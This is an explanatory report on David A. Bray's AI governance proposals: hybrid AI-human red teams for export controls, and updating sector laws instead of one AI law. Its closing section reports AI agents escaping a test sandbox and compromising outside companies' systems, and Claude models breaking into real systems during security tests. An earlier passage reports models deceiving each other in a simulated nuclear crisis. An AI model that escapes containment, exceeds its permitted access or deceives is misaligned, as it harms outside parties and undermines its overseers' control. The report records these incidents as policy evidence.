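# David A. Bray's views on AI governance at the Stimson Center

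## Bray's position at the Stimson Center and the texts that set out his views

David A. Bray is an American technology executive and former federal official who writes and speaks on how governments should handle artificial intelligence (AI). He is a distinguished fellow at the Henry L. Stimson Center, a non-partisan think tank in Washington, and chairs the Accelerator of its Alfred Lee Loomis Innovation Council (Loomis Council). Most of his recent work on AI concerns US policy: technology export controls, federal legislation, and public agencies' use of AI. Of his main texts since 2024, the Stimson Center published only one, a policy memo. Most of the others came out through Congress or the National Academy of Public Administration, and Bray did not always write as a Stimson fellow.

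### Career before Stimson

Bray's online CV, Bold.pro's *Dr. David Bray*, lists a double bachelor's degree in computing and biology from Emory University, a master's in public health informatics and a doctorate in information systems. He then held postdoctoral posts at Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), where he worked on collective intelligence, the study of how groups solve problems, including groups that combine people and machines. His later proposal for mixed teams of people and AI clearly resembles this earlier work.

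From 2000 to 2005 he headed information technology for the Bioterrorism Preparedness and Response Program at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the US public health agency. His team of about 21 technologists supported the program through the anthrax attacks of 2001 and later outbreaks of West Nile virus, SARS and monkeypox. The team also set up electronic reporting for a network of laboratories that test for biological threats. In 2012 he became executive director of a national commission that reviewed the research and development programs of the US intelligence agencies.

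Bray was chief information officer of the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the US regulator of broadcasting and telecommunications, from 2013 to 2017. He took over more than 207 computer systems across 18 bureaus and offices. By his own account in the Bold.pro CV, his staff moved the FCC's remaining systems to commercial hosting in under two years, and the share of the technology budget spent on upkeep fell from over 85% to under 50%.

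Bray left government to direct the People-Centered Internet coalition, chaired by Vint Cerf, who helped design the internet's basic protocols. The coalition sought support and funding for internet projects that would measurably improve people's lives. In the same years Bray held a post at Hu-manity, a startup that campaigned for people to have a continuing say in how their data is used. He also discussed consent to the use of personal data in his testimony to Congress. In 2026 the Marconi Society, which honors work in communications technology, chose Bray for its first award for excellence in AI, citing his work at the CDC, the FCC and the coalition. Cerf, a former chairman of the Society, gave the tribute in the announcement. He has worked with Bray since 2010, so the tribute is more a colleague's opinion than an outside assessment.

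Bray's earlier job most like his present one was at the Atlantic Council, another Washington think tank. He joined in December 2019 to build its GeoTech Center, which dealt with the effects of new technology and data on relations between states. He also ran the Center's Commission on the Geopolitical Impacts of New Technologies and Data. Its members, according to George Mason University's *David Bray*, included Senators Warner and Portman and Representatives DelBene and McCaul, two from each party. The Commission reported in 2021 on subjects including cybersecurity, supply chains and trust in AI. According to Bray's CV, the Center also won a $1.35 million State Department award to train leaders around the world on AI and geopolitics.

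Bray has run government systems in emergencies and brought officials together with companies. His texts on AI reflect that experience. They contain many proposals for how institutions should work, but few experiments and little legal drafting.

### The Stimson Center and the Loomis Council

The Stimson Center was founded in the last years of the Cold War. It says its purpose is to promote international security and shared prosperity through research, analysis and policy innovation. It has more than 100 scholars and affiliates.

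The Loomis Council is a membership body inside the Center. Bray told Congress in 2025 that it brings industry leaders together to help them adapt projects to new developments in AI. The Center reported in *Stimson Staff and Affiliates Appointed to Biden-Harris Administration Roles* that two members had left the Council for government jobs: Melanie Nakagawa joined the National Security Council staff, and Sonny Hashmi went to run the federal government's central purchasing service.

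Companies help pay for the Council. The Stimson Center's *Loomis Envoys* describes Envoys as sponsoring members who supply "sustaining capital" for the Council's work. In return, each Envoy gets at least one chance to host an event about its own company, where Council members give their views without attribution. Envoys also receive an annual private briefing from Stimson experts on a subject of their choice, invitations to other Stimson events, and public acknowledgement. Many think tanks have sponsors, and the page doesn't name any of the Council's. Still, Bray holds a senior post on a council that advises on technology and has a reason to stay on good terms with the companies that fund it.

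His duties in these posts are less clear. Bray describes his fellowship as covering data, AI, technology and their global impact. It evidently allows him to do a good deal of other work, since he has held the same title at the Atlantic Council, at Business Executives for National Security and, by 2026, at the German Marshall Fund of the United States. His biographies list him as chair of the Accelerator without describing the duties, and the Center's page for Envoys does not mention the Accelerator. Neither title makes him a spokesman for the Center. The proposals in the Stimson memo are his own, and he signed it in his own name.

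### Dates and titles

Bray dates his Stimson fellowship to 2021, when the GeoTech Commission finished its work. He stayed on at the Atlantic Council as a distinguished fellow through 2022. That November, the National Defense Industrial Association, a trade body for military suppliers, listed him at both think tanks in the heading of its conference biography, *Dr. David Bray* (2022). The IBM Center for The Business of Government, a research program on public management, also listed the two fellowships side by side in a biography. What appears to be a later version opens with the Stimson post and the Accelerator, and no longer mentions the Atlantic Council in its first line. The Atlantic Council's *David Bray* now describes him as a former fellow. The overlap therefore lasted up to two years, and a text by Bray from 2021 or 2022 could belong to either institution.

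His title at the Loomis Council has changed too. According to his CV, he was co-chair from 2021 and became chair of the Accelerator in 2024. Some online profiles still give the older title, including The Cipher Brief's *David Bray*. The documents from a 2025 congressional hearing are also inconsistent. The witness list, House Judiciary Committee Democrats' *AI at a Crossroads*, lists him as a "Loomis Council Member", while the contents page of the official record has "Chair, Loomis Council Member", which a reader could take to mean that he chairs the whole Council. Bray introduced himself at the hearing as chair of the Accelerator and has used that title since.

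### Business and advisory ties

Bray gave four affiliations when he opened his testimony to a House subcommittee on September 18, 2025, as the House Judiciary Committee's *AI at a Crossroads* (2025) records. One was the Accelerator. The other three were as follows:

- LeadDoAdapt Ventures, of which he is principal and chief executive, is his own firm. It advises boards and helps to start technology businesses.
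- The General Catalyst Institute, to which he is a senior advisor, is the policy arm of a venture capital firm. General Catalyst says that the Institute works with policymakers and startups to shape policy on AI, healthcare, defense, manufacturing and energy. It offers the companies in the firm's portfolio advocacy, regulatory advice and help in forming partnerships with governments.
- The National Academy of Public Administration, which elected him a fellow in 2023, is a non-partisan body concerned with how government runs. Bray has helped to lead its work on AI in public service.

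Two of these posts tie him to companies with a stake in AI policy, and his CV adds details that his opening statement left out. Since 2022 he has been co-founder and chief executive of a planned $1 billion company that would combine space, air and AI data. The CV also lists strategy or board roles since 2019 with an unnamed AI company, the role of board chair at a privacy-focused collaboration platform, and investments in financial technology and biotechnology startups.

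Bray advises lawmakers on AI while working with firms that the resulting rules would affect. At the hearing he asked for a "light touch policy framework", which many startups and their investors also want. He also asked for people to have more say over when AI systems use their data. That would burden some AI developers, but it might bring customers to privacy businesses like the one whose board he chairs. None of this shows that a client shaped his recommendations, and he declared the main ties at the start. But the ties are a reason to judge his proposals on their arguments and evidence, and to give less weight to his standing as a neutral expert.

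### The main texts

Seven texts since 2024 contain most of what Bray has argued about AI:

- March 2024: Bray's *Given Our GenAI Era* (2024), slides for a talk on generative AI and deterrence, on the website of the research company NSI, with his Stimson address as the contact.
- Around the start of 2025: the Stimson Center's *Hybrid AI and Human Red Teams*, a policy memo that Bray signed as Accelerator chair and distinguished fellow.
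- Undated: Bray's *Hybrid AI-Human Red Teams*, a companion article for organizations in general, on the security and technology site OODA Loop, with his Stimson biography attached.
- September 18, 2025: testimony to the House Judiciary Committee's subcommittee on courts, intellectual property, AI and the internet, as a witness with the four affiliations above.
- April 20, 2026: Bray's *The Human Agency Paradox*, an essay for the National Academy of Public Administration, as an Academy fellow.
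- April 27, 2026: Bray's *From Principles to Practice* (2026), the second essay in the series, for the same publisher and in the same capacity.
- May 4, 2026: Bray's *Leading Positive Change* (2026), the third essay, again as an Academy fellow.

The memo appears to date from the weeks around the January 2025 inauguration, because Bray refers in it to events of early December 2024 and addresses his advice to "the new Trump administration". It is part of the Red Cell Project, a series that Stimson runs with the magazine *The National Interest*. The project is named after a unit that the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) set up after the attacks of September 11, 2001 to challenge its own analysts' assumptions.

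Bray already pointed readers to that project in the 2024 slides. In them, he argued that technology once available only to the intelligence services of major nations had spread to the general public over fifty years, while defense, security and civil society had not adapted. He also suggested that local and more agile methods might replace the AI of the day, which needed large amounts of data. He returned to this subject eighteen months later, when he told the House subcommittee about newer AI models that learn faster from less data and use less energy.

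The 2026 essays need the most care over attribution, because Bray wrote them for the Academy while he still held both Stimson titles. The IBM Center also published *From Principles to Practice*, crediting him as an Academy fellow and describing the series as a collaboration with the Academy. On May 21, 2026, the Academy followed the essays with an online panel on the same theme, *Advancing Trust and Human Agency in AI-Era Governance* (2026).

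### Three ideas

Bray's memo is about export controls, which are government restrictions on selling or transferring technology abroad. He thinks the U.S. government issues them without asking how a rival might turn them to its advantage. He proposes using a red team, a group that thinks like an adversary to find weaknesses in a plan, policy or system. In his "hybrid" version, AI generates and sifts the scenarios, while people judge them and add what the software missed. He wants this review done before the government issues any technology policy.

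In his testimony to Congress, Bray argued for updating the laws that already govern particular fields, such as health privacy and banking, rather than passing one sweeping law on AI. The main dispute at the hearing was over preemption. The other witnesses disagreed on whether Congress should use federal law to stop states from regulating AI.

The essays for the Academy address human agency, a person's ability to make meaningful choices and to contest decisions that affect them. Bray observes that people have more technological options than ever, yet millions of Americans report feeling less in control of their lives. He would judge an AI system by whether it expands the choices people can really make.

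## Testing technology policies with teams of people and AI

Bray's memo, *Hybrid AI and Human Red Teams*, probably came out around March 2025. The Stimson Center's list of publications, which appears to run from newest to oldest, places it directly above the center's commentary *Which Future for Ukraine*. That commentary opens with President Trump's Oval Office quarrel with President Zelenskyy on February 28. Bray may have written the memo some weeks earlier, around the inauguration.

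The memo is part of a series that the Stimson Center's *The Red Cell* describes as a "devil's advocate approach to US foreign policy". Contributors are supposed to argue for unorthodox ideas, and Bray does not discuss objections to his.

### The argument and the proposals

Bray's target is the belief that geopolitical analysis is enough when officials draft export controls. He gives three reasons for doubting it:

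- Technology now changes faster than geopolitical analysis can follow. Steam engines made train robbery possible, and in the same way a rule that protects US technology can give adversaries an opening worse than the original threat.
- During the Cold War the National Security Council (NSC), the president's forum for foreign and defense policy, was good at anticipating how adversaries might exploit US technology policies. Bray thinks it has since neglected this work.
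- AI can quickly generate many scenarios of how an adversary might turn a policy to its own use. Banks already pair fraud-detection software with human investigators, and Bray wants something similar for policy.

Bray therefore proposes that the government set up a standing red team for technology policy, that the NSC resume studying how adversaries could exploit proposed controls, and that every new technology policy be required to pass a review by people and AI before it takes effect.

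The AI on the team would map supply chains, simulate an adversary's responses and look for alternative sources of the restricted goods. People would judge the diplomatic consequences, check whether the findings are realistic and add what the AI missed. Bray does not say who would sit on the team, whether it could block a policy, or what counts as a technology policy. His examples range from chip controls to the protection of critical infrastructure and rules on where companies must store data, so the mandatory review could cover many decisions.

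Bray offers no example of the Cold War practice he wants to restore. An article in the defense magazine War on the Rocks lends some support to the idea that red teaming has declined more widely in the armed forces. It argues that the US military spends billions on predicting its adversaries and almost nothing on testing its own plans, partly because of this decline. Unlike Bray, the article recommends training all planners to test assumptions, and building red-team skills rather than red teams. A standing team would be easier to make mandatory, though planners might come to treat testing assumptions as somebody else's job.

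### A worked case: chip controls and China's metals

The United States restricted China's access to AI chips and chipmaking equipment in October 2022 and expanded the controls in 2023 and 2024, according to the Wilson Center's *America's AI Strategy*. China responded by restricting exports of gallium and germanium, two metals that chipmakers use. Bray writes that a hybrid team could have predicted this and prepared countermeasures. Under his division of labor, the review would have gone roughly like this:

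1. Officials give the team a draft of the chip controls.
2. The AI maps the supply chains of American and allied chipmakers and picks out the materials that China dominates, including gallium and germanium.
3. The AI simulates Chinese responses, such as restricting those materials or buying chips through front companies.
4. People judge which responses Beijing would probably choose, and look for any that the AI left out.
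5. The NSC receives the analysis and decides whether to change the controls, line up other suppliers first, or go ahead and accept the risk.

Bray's memo treats gallium and germanium as rare earths, but neither is among the 17 elements in that group. This mistake would matter at the second step. Producers get most gallium from aluminum refining and much germanium from zinc refining, so a search for alternative rare earth suppliers would turn up the wrong companies.

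Bray also dates China's response to 2022–2023 in one passage and to December 2024 in another. China acted twice, first requiring export licenses for the two metals in 2023 and then banning their sale to the United States in December 2024. By the time of the ban, nobody needed AI to see that China might restrict these metals, because it had already done so. It would have been harder to predict in October 2022, when officials would have needed the prediction.

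Bray reports no trial in which an AI system made that prediction. Running one now would be awkward because current models were trained on text about what happened. Researchers would need to use an older model or record predictions about controls still in draft. They would also have to count false alarms, because a system that lists two hundred possible reprisals will often include the right one but be little help to an official who can prepare for only five.

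### Iran's front companies and Russia's rocket engine

Bray's other two examples are weaker. He writes that between 2015 and 2020 Iran used front companies and intermediaries in other countries to get around US controls on dual-use technologies, which have both civilian and military uses. He says Iran then opened these networks to other countries under similar restrictions, but he names no company or client country. The basic method was hardly a surprise by then, since the US trade embargo on Iran dates from 1995. *To Win the AI Race, Bolster Export Control Enforcement with Intelligence* (2025), from the Washington think tank CNAS, lists smuggling and shell companies among the known ways around US controls. It criticizes officials for investigating violations afterward instead of uncovering these routes early. Better enforcement would do more about this problem than a review of draft policies.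 Bray does propose using AI to continuously watch company registrations, payments and shipping routes for signs of front companies, which is closer to enforcement.

Bray's Russian case is the RD-180 rocket engine. He writes that from 2014 to 2018 Russia marketed it to European and Asian countries as free of the burdens of US arms-export rules, and gained market share as a result. He names no European or Asian buyer. The engine's main customer was the United States, which used it to power the Atlas V, a rocket that launched many military satellites. The RD-180 is therefore a better example of American dependence on a Russian supplier than of a US export control that backfired.

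All three cases are also poor examples of Bray's point about the speed of technology. Front companies, rival suppliers and restrictions on raw materials are old methods, and ordinary trade or geopolitical analysis could have identified each of them. The cases give officials a reason to study adversaries' responses, but they do not show that doing so required AI.

### How well AI models play and predict adversaries

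There is little public research on AI in foreign policy. Pozniak and Sania (2026), in *The Foreign Policy AI Evaluation Gap*, screened 79,954 papers, mostly by title and abstract, and found 12 that evaluated AI for statecraft. Seven of those used strategy games such as *Diplomacy* as a stand-in for real statecraft.

Solopova, Skorik and colleagues (2026) studied a setting closer to Bray's in *LLMs as Strategic Actors*. They gave six language models the same briefings and menus of actions that groups of MBA students had received in four crisis simulations. The simulations covered the Arctic, the Middle East, US-China rivalry over Taiwan, and a wildfire in the United States. The models chose the same action as the students in 25–54% of first-round decisions and 16–33% of second-round ones. Part of this drop may come from the design, because the wildfire exercise produced the highest agreement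 and had only one round.

More important for a red team, the models mostly justified their choices in terms of stability and cooperation, with "limited adversarial reasoning". A model that predicts de-escalation from every side would be a poor guide to Chinese retaliation. However, agreement with students doesn't show that a strategy is good, and the instructions may greatly affect the models' choices. Solopova and colleagues contrast their results with Payne's *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), in which leading models played opposing leaders in a simulated nuclear crisis. Those models deceived each other by signaling one thing and doing another, and they reasoned about what the other side believed.

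Two exercises at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, also gave AI an adversary's role. In one, *Red Kraken*, an AI agent played China in a cyber conflict with a US side. It first disrupted the contractors that supply the US military. When the US side kept spreading its defenses widely, the agent attacked undefended logistics software and corrupted the data that planners relied on. A red team needs to adapt in this way, though this example comes from a single exercise.

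For CSIS's *What Could a Trump Peace Plan in Ukraine Look Like?*, researchers had GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, answer survey questions as national leaders. They asked each question 1,000 times and averaged the answers. The model's answers made Moscow seem far less flexible on Ukrainian rearmament than most human experts thought it was. Averaging reduces random variation but doesn't correct a model's consistent bias, and the comparison doesn't show whether the model or the experts were right about Moscow.

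AI has a stronger record in forecasting. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* finds that the leading systems forecast about as well as people with exceptional forecasting records. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the human scores date from a single round in 2024. Good Judgment is a forecasting firm with an interest in the answer, but its objection is fair.

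Newer contests between people and AI largely overcome the objection. In 2026, an AI won the seasonal Metaculus Cup, a forecasting tournament, for the first time (Hindustan Times, *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*, 2026). *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) describes a contest between ten professional forecasters and a team of the ten best bots. The professionals won by 0.26 points per question, a gap that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.935). In the second quarter of 2025, they had led by about 20 points. The choice of system still matters, since a team of all 274 bots trailed the professionals by 12 points.

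In most of these contests, forecasters predict whether something will happen. A policy red team asks conditional questions, such as whether China will restrict gallium if the United States restricts these chips. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, puts conditional forecasts first among the remaining challenges for AI forecasters. Conditional forecasts are also hard to score, because nobody observes what would have happened if the government had made the opposite choice.

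### Mixed teams compared with people or AI alone

Bray's proposal also depends on people and AI working well together. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) provides the best evidence on this, pooling 370 results from 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. It measures differences as Hedges' g, the gap between two averages in standard deviations. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium.

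Teams of people and AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than either people or AI alone, whichever was better (g = −0.23). The teams outperformed both when people were better than the AI (g = 0.46), but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (g = −0.54).

In one of the experiments, for example, people asked to spot fake hotel reviews were right 55% of the time, the AI 73% and the two together 69%. In classifying pictures of birds, people were right 81% of the time, the AI again 73% and the two together 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people's skill at a task determines whether they know when to overrule the AI.

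Newer AI has not changed the average result. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) used AI agents to find and analyze 420 papers on generative AI. Teams again did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than the better of people alone or AI alone (g = −0.35), although only 171 of the 1,955 results allowed the second comparison. Teams tended to do better when people and AI handled different parts of the task, but this association across studies does not prove that dividing the work improved results.

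How Bray's team should work depends on which comparison the government cares about. Officials cannot hand export policy over to a machine, so the relevant alternative may be people working alone, and the evidence favors his teams over that alternative. Under his plan, AI would generate scenarios and people would judge them. In the 2024 analysis, teams did worse than the better of people or AI alone on tasks that involved choosing among fixed options (g = −0.27), and showed a gain too uncertain to rely on in tasks that involved creating content (g = 0.19). Writing scenarios is closer to creating content, while ranking them by likelihood is closer to choosing among options. If AI becomes the better judge of likelihood, human corrections could make the ranking worse. However, none of the pooled results comes from a policy red team, so this is an inference from other kinds of work.

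The people on the team may matter more than the choice of model. *Human Capital, Not Model Benchmarks, Predicts Hybrid Intelligence in Forecasting (2026)* reports an experiment with 78 people in 26 teams, 14 of which could use a language model. Some participants simply adopted the model's answer, some used it to check their own guess, and others reasoned back and forth with it. Participants developed these habits on their own, so the study cannot show which one Bray's analysts should learn.

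In his OODA Loop article, Bray makes much stronger claims and recommends hybrid red teams to organizations of every kind. He writes that "the methodology is proven" and that the time for gradual adoption has passed, but he describes no trial and no organization that has used the method. He suggests measuring success by whether organizations find weaknesses earlier, respond to incidents faster and predict threats more accurately. An organization could use these measures to compare a hybrid team, a human team and an AI system on the same plans. Bray also looks ahead to active inference, an approach to AI drawn from neuroscience in which a system acts to reduce its uncertainty about the world. He thinks such systems could develop a form of curiosity, which for now he counts as a human contribution.

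### Delay, cost and adoption

Bray expects the review to save time. Departments now examine a policy one after another, and he thinks a single AI-assisted analysis could replace much of that process. That could work if the departments accepted the shared analysis. If each still insisted on its own review, the red team would add another step, and a rule covering every technology policy would then delay minor and urgent measures along with major ones. A pilot limited to large export controls would show whether the review saves more time than it adds.

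Officials who accurately predict retaliation against chip controls would still have to decide whether to issue them. Bresnick (2026), in *U.S. Semiconductors and China's AI Military Ambitions*, argues that China's controls on rare earths frightened Washington into a détente over technology, and that the United States may be giving up long-term advantage for short-term stability. An official who shares that view might build up supplies and issue the chip controls anyway. Another might decide that the disruption to manufacturers would be too great. A red team looks for what could go wrong with a policy, so someone else has to estimate what the policy would achieve and what would happen without it.

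It is unclear whether any government has adopted a review like the one Bray proposes. Pozniak and Sania report that AI is already used in foreign-policy work, but governments have reasons to hide how they use and test it, and some testing may be classified. Using AI to analyze a crisis or draft a document would fall well short of Bray's plan, which requires a review before every new technology policy.

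## Updating sector laws instead of passing one broad AI law

At the House subcommittee hearing on September 18, 2025, Bray described his plan to update existing laws field by field as a domain-specific approach. Members spent most of the hearing on preemption of state AI laws instead.

### The dispute over state AI laws

That summer, Republicans in Congress had tried to impose a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws through a large budget bill. Seventeen Republican governors wrote to oppose the moratorium, and the Senate rejected it 99 to 1. According to the House Judiciary Committee record, some members still wanted some form of preemption. The subcommittee's chair, Darrell Issa, a California Republican, counted about a thousand pieces of AI legislation across the states. He warned that conflicting rules could cause American companies to lose their lead over China.

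Jamie Raskin, the full committee's senior Democrat, answered that a patchwork of state laws is how federalism works. States try things out, and Congress draws on the results when it writes a national law. He said it would have made no sense to abolish state child labor and pollution laws before federal ones existed. Hank Johnson, the subcommittee's senior Democrat, worried that if Congress preempted the whole field, people might lose the right to sue for negligence under the common law, the rules that judges have built up case by case. Megan Garcia, who attended the hearing, was suing Character Technologies and Google after her 14-year-old son died by suicide following conversations with a chatbot.

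Bray was one of four witnesses. Adam Thierer, of the free-market R Street Institute, and Kevin Frazier, a fellow at the University of Texas law school, wanted Congress to take charge of how companies develop AI models. Neil Richards, a law professor at Washington University, opposed broad preemption. Bray spoke first and did not mention preemption.

### Bray's principles and recommendations

Bray began with three principles:

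- AI is advancing alongside space technology, biotechnology, quantum technology, sensors and robots. Policy should recognize how these depend on each other, which he said calls for a light touch.
- AI methods differ in their risks and benefits, and policy should reflect the differences.
- AI will keep improving, so policy has to adapt.

He then made three recommendations:

- Policy should advance freedom, human agency and individual liberties while the United States competes with China.
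- Congress should upgrade existing laws for particular fields, which he called "more pragmatic" than sweeping new AI rules.
- Officials should work out where light-touch policy is needed to protect those freedoms, including people's choice about when an AI may use their data.

Links between technologies don't obviously call for a light touch. At the same hearing, Frazier said AI had made it easier to create and use biological weapons. A link like that could justify stricter rules for some systems, but it could also justify rules that officials can change quickly, which may be closer to what Bray meant.

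Bray's three examples of laws to update include the Privacy Act of 1974 and the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA). The Privacy Act governs the records that federal agencies keep about individuals. HIPAA protects medical information held by healthcare providers, insurers and firms that work for them. In both cases, he wants Congress to consider how the speed, scale and scope of AI change the risks. He did not propose any wording, but he might have in mind problems such as the matching of anonymized records to people. HIPAA stops protecting medical records once their holder has removed names and other identifying details, and AI could make it easier to work out whose they are.

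His third example was Congress's work on stablecoins, digital tokens meant to hold a steady value, usually one dollar. This example fits his argument less well than he suggested, because the GENIUS Act of July 2025 created a new licensing system for stablecoin issuers rather than only adjusting old banking laws. It does show that Congress can legislate for one new product without trying to regulate all of digital finance.

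### Whether sector laws are more pragmatic

There is some evidence that narrow laws pass more easily. Thierer reminded the subcommittee that Congress had overwhelmingly passed the Take It Down Act, which requires online platforms to remove intimate images, including AI-generated ones, posted without the subject's consent. Broad privacy legislation has done worse. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, an advocacy group, recalls in its *Testimony on H.R. 8413, the SECURE Data Act* a general privacy bill that cleared its House committee by 53 votes to 2 but never became law.

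Updating old laws can be slow too. Congress last made major changes to the Privacy Act in 1988, when it added rules on matching records between government computers. Someone would also have to decide which sector laws to update first, and Bray did not rank his examples.

Sector laws also leave gaps. A person who describes an illness to a general-purpose chatbot usually has no HIPAA protection, because the company running the chatbot is neither a healthcare provider nor an insurer. The Privacy Act doesn't apply either, since the company isn't a federal agency. Congress could extend HIPAA to such companies, but that wouldn't protect what people tell a chatbot about other subjects, such as financial worries and family disputes. Richards told the subcommittee that the United States is the only advanced economy without a general privacy statute. For personal data, at least, one law covering every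 field may be simpler than a long series of extensions.

Regulating uses is still a sensible place to start. Koonin says regulating AI in hiring, lending, medical diagnosis and similar uses is feasible and already under way, partly through guidance from the agencies responsible for each sector. Those agencies have inspectors, legal powers and staff who know the ordinary mistakes in their field.

### AI methods and their uses

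Bray favors working field by field mainly because risk depends on both the AI method and what people use it for. A clinic can tolerate an odd sentence in an appointment reminder written by a language model, but not an odd drug dose from the same model. An expert system, a program that applies rules written by people, might need less testing for dosing than a language model because a pharmacist can read its rules.

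Bray told the subcommittee that expert systems and computer vision "follow predictable outcomes", while generative AI is less predictable. That is fair for expert systems but overstates how predictable computer vision is. Most current vision systems learn from examples, as language models do, and can fail unexpectedly on images unlike those they learned from. A regulator who relied on Bray's grouping might not test a medical scanner enough.

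If methods matter, agencies also need to agree on what to call them. Thierer warned that dozens of different state definitions of key terms would discourage AI development. Federal agencies could cause similar confusion if each wrote its own definition of generative AI into its rules. Shared definitions from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal standards agency, would help without requiring a sweeping law.

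Bray would regulate applications of AI, not the underlying technology. Representative Ben Cline asked him whether Congress should avoid repeating the mistakes of the early internet, when broad legal protections shielded platforms from liability. Bray replied that those laws suited the 1990s, when the aim was to bring the internet to the whole country, but that the law might need adjusting for later applications. He said Congress should act against AI applications that harm people, including children, "while not limiting innovation on the technology".

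Copyright does not fit the distinction between regulating how AI is used and regulating how it is built. Cline asked whether AI platforms should be as accountable as any other business, including for respecting copyright, and Bray answered "Absolutely". But many copyright disputes concern the works that companies copy to train a model, before anyone uses it, so enforcing copyright in those cases affects how companies build the technology. Bray hopes that creators will license their data through federated learning, which trains a model without moving the data from where it is held. That might reduce disputes, but courts would still have to decide what developers may do without a license.

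### Where Bray stands on preemption

The other witnesses agreed on more than their opening statements suggested. Frazier argued from the Constitution that a state's authority ends at its borders, and that rules on training a model affect everyone who uses it. The Supreme Court has let California set standards for pork sold in the state, but Frazier said AI is different because farmers can afford to build new pens for one market, while training a second leading model would be "a billion dollar undertaking". He would let states regulate how schools and healthcare use AI.

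Thierer wanted Congress to preempt state rules on frontier models (the most capable ones) and state requirements for algorithmic bias audits. Under his plan, states could still enforce their ordinary laws on fraud, civil rights and consumer protection.

Richards called broad preemption reckless because nobody can yet foresee all of AI's harms. He said states had provided data breach notification and many other protections that Congress had failed to provide. But Representative Ted Lieu asked him how a company could cope if one state required no testing of a model, another required tests in 27 areas and a third in 35. Richards conceded this would be very challenging and said he would welcome a reasonable federal AI statute that displaced some state law.

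Bray did not argue for or against preemption at the hearing. He came closest when Issa asked whether people harmed by AI must have a reasonable cause of action (legal grounds to sue) in state law if federal law provides none. Bray replied, "That is fully correct." The record also lists written answers he gave Issa afterward, so this short reply may not be his full view.

The reply rules out one kind of preemption, in which Congress abolishes state claims and puts nothing in their place. But a right to sue helps people only after they have been harmed, and it does not settle whether a state may require a company to test a model or publish a safety plan before any harm occurs. Someone who agreed with Bray on this point could support either Thierer or Richards on the rest.

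Bray's recommendation fits easily with the case for state law. Representative Zoe Lofgren, a Democrat whose district includes part of Silicon Valley, said she very much agreed that upgrading sector laws was more pragmatic than sweeping regulation, and added that this approach would also need room for state laws. She thought the European Union was wrong to micromanage how AI systems work, but she objected to preempting state laws while Congress had nothing to replace them.

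Existing sector laws support her reading. HIPAA generally leaves stricter state privacy laws in force, and states handle most insurance regulation. The GENIUS Act lets smaller stablecoin issuers choose state supervision if the state's rules are close enough to the federal ones. If Congress followed Bray's advice, it would therefore have to settle preemption separately in each law it updated. That would avoid a single national fight, but companies selling one model in every sector would wait longer to learn which rules apply.

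Bray described the roles of different levels of government in more detail in *From Principles to Practice* (2026), which Bray wrote for the National Academy of Public Administration as one of its fellows. Bray again rejected "one-size-fits-all regulations" and applied the domain-specific approach to other technologies. Local governments would set drone policies that reflect what their communities want, states would upgrade health and safety rules for biotechnology, and the national government would balance commercial and public interests in space. Sensor networks and robots would involve every level of government.

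This is a clear role for states and cities, though Bray did not take a side in the essay on preemption of AI laws. Preemption also affects his drone example. The federal government controls the safety of US airspace, and in 2017 a federal court struck down parts of a drone ordinance in Newton, Massachusetts, because they conflicted with federal rules. A city can therefore consult its residents about drones but lack the power to do what they want.

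### Preemption after the hearing

Eleven days after the hearing, California enacted SB 53, a law on the most capable AI models. It requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents, and it protects employees who raise concerns. Frazier had called the bill the "least bad" state measure of its kind. He liked its disclosure and whistleblower provisions but wanted them in federal law. Unlike the updates Bray recommended, SB 53 applies to developers regardless of their customers' field.

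Supporters of preemption in Congress kept trying, including by seeking to put a moratorium in the annual defense authorization bill, a route that the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), a legal research group, thought unlikely to succeed. After legislation failed, President Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws in December 2025. According to ArcaMax, he directed federal agencies to sue states whose AI laws are "onerous" and to limit those states' access to certain federal funds, including broadband money. He also asked two advisers, Michael Kratsios and David Sacks, to draft recommendations for a national standard that would preempt state laws.

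An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so the administration still needed Congress or the courts. When Kratsios testified to a House panel in January 2026, Representative Jay Obernolte was preparing a Great American AI Act, according to Tech Policy Press' *OSTP Director Kratsios Testifies on Trump AI Action Plan*. Among other things, the bill would give a firmer legal basis to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the part of NIST that works on advanced models. Thierer had asked Congress to give the center a larger role, but Lofgren had doubted that NIST could take on more work after the administration's cuts.

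Even a moderate preemption law could endanger the right to sue that Bray endorsed. Thierer and others would exempt "generally applicable" laws, meaning roughly those that do not single out AI. LawAI's *AI Preemption and "Generally Applicable" Laws* predicts extensive litigation over that phrase and conflicting rulings from different courts. An ordinary negligence claim would probably survive, but a claim based on a state law about chatbots and children might not, and a family could spend years finding out whether theirs did. Congress could better protect the right to sue by listing the kinds of lawsuit that remain available.

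### Agents that cross sectors

The domain-specific approach works least well for general-purpose agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks with many kinds of software. Suppose a clinic lets an agent handle its email, payments and staff records. The agent misreads an instruction, sends patient files to a supplier, pays a false invoice and deletes an employee's leave record. Health, banking and employment law might each cover part of the damage, but there may be no agency that sees the whole pattern or has the power to make the developer fix the model, and the same fault could be affecting thousands of other businesses.

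An agent can also do harm before anyone deploys it in a particular sector. LawAI (2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the UK's AI Security Institute disclosed serious failures to contain AI agents in the summer of 2026. In July, OpenAI agents escaped a sandbox, a closed environment for testing, and compromised the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) describes Claude models that broke into real outside systems during security tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation, but a setup mistake had connected them to the internet.

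Health and banking laws would not have applied to these tests just because an agent was running. The main federal hacking law covers every sector, but it generally requires a person to have acted knowingly or intentionally, which is hard to show when a developer did not expect the break-in. The hacked companies might sue for negligence, but they would first have to discover the intrusion and trace it to the developer.

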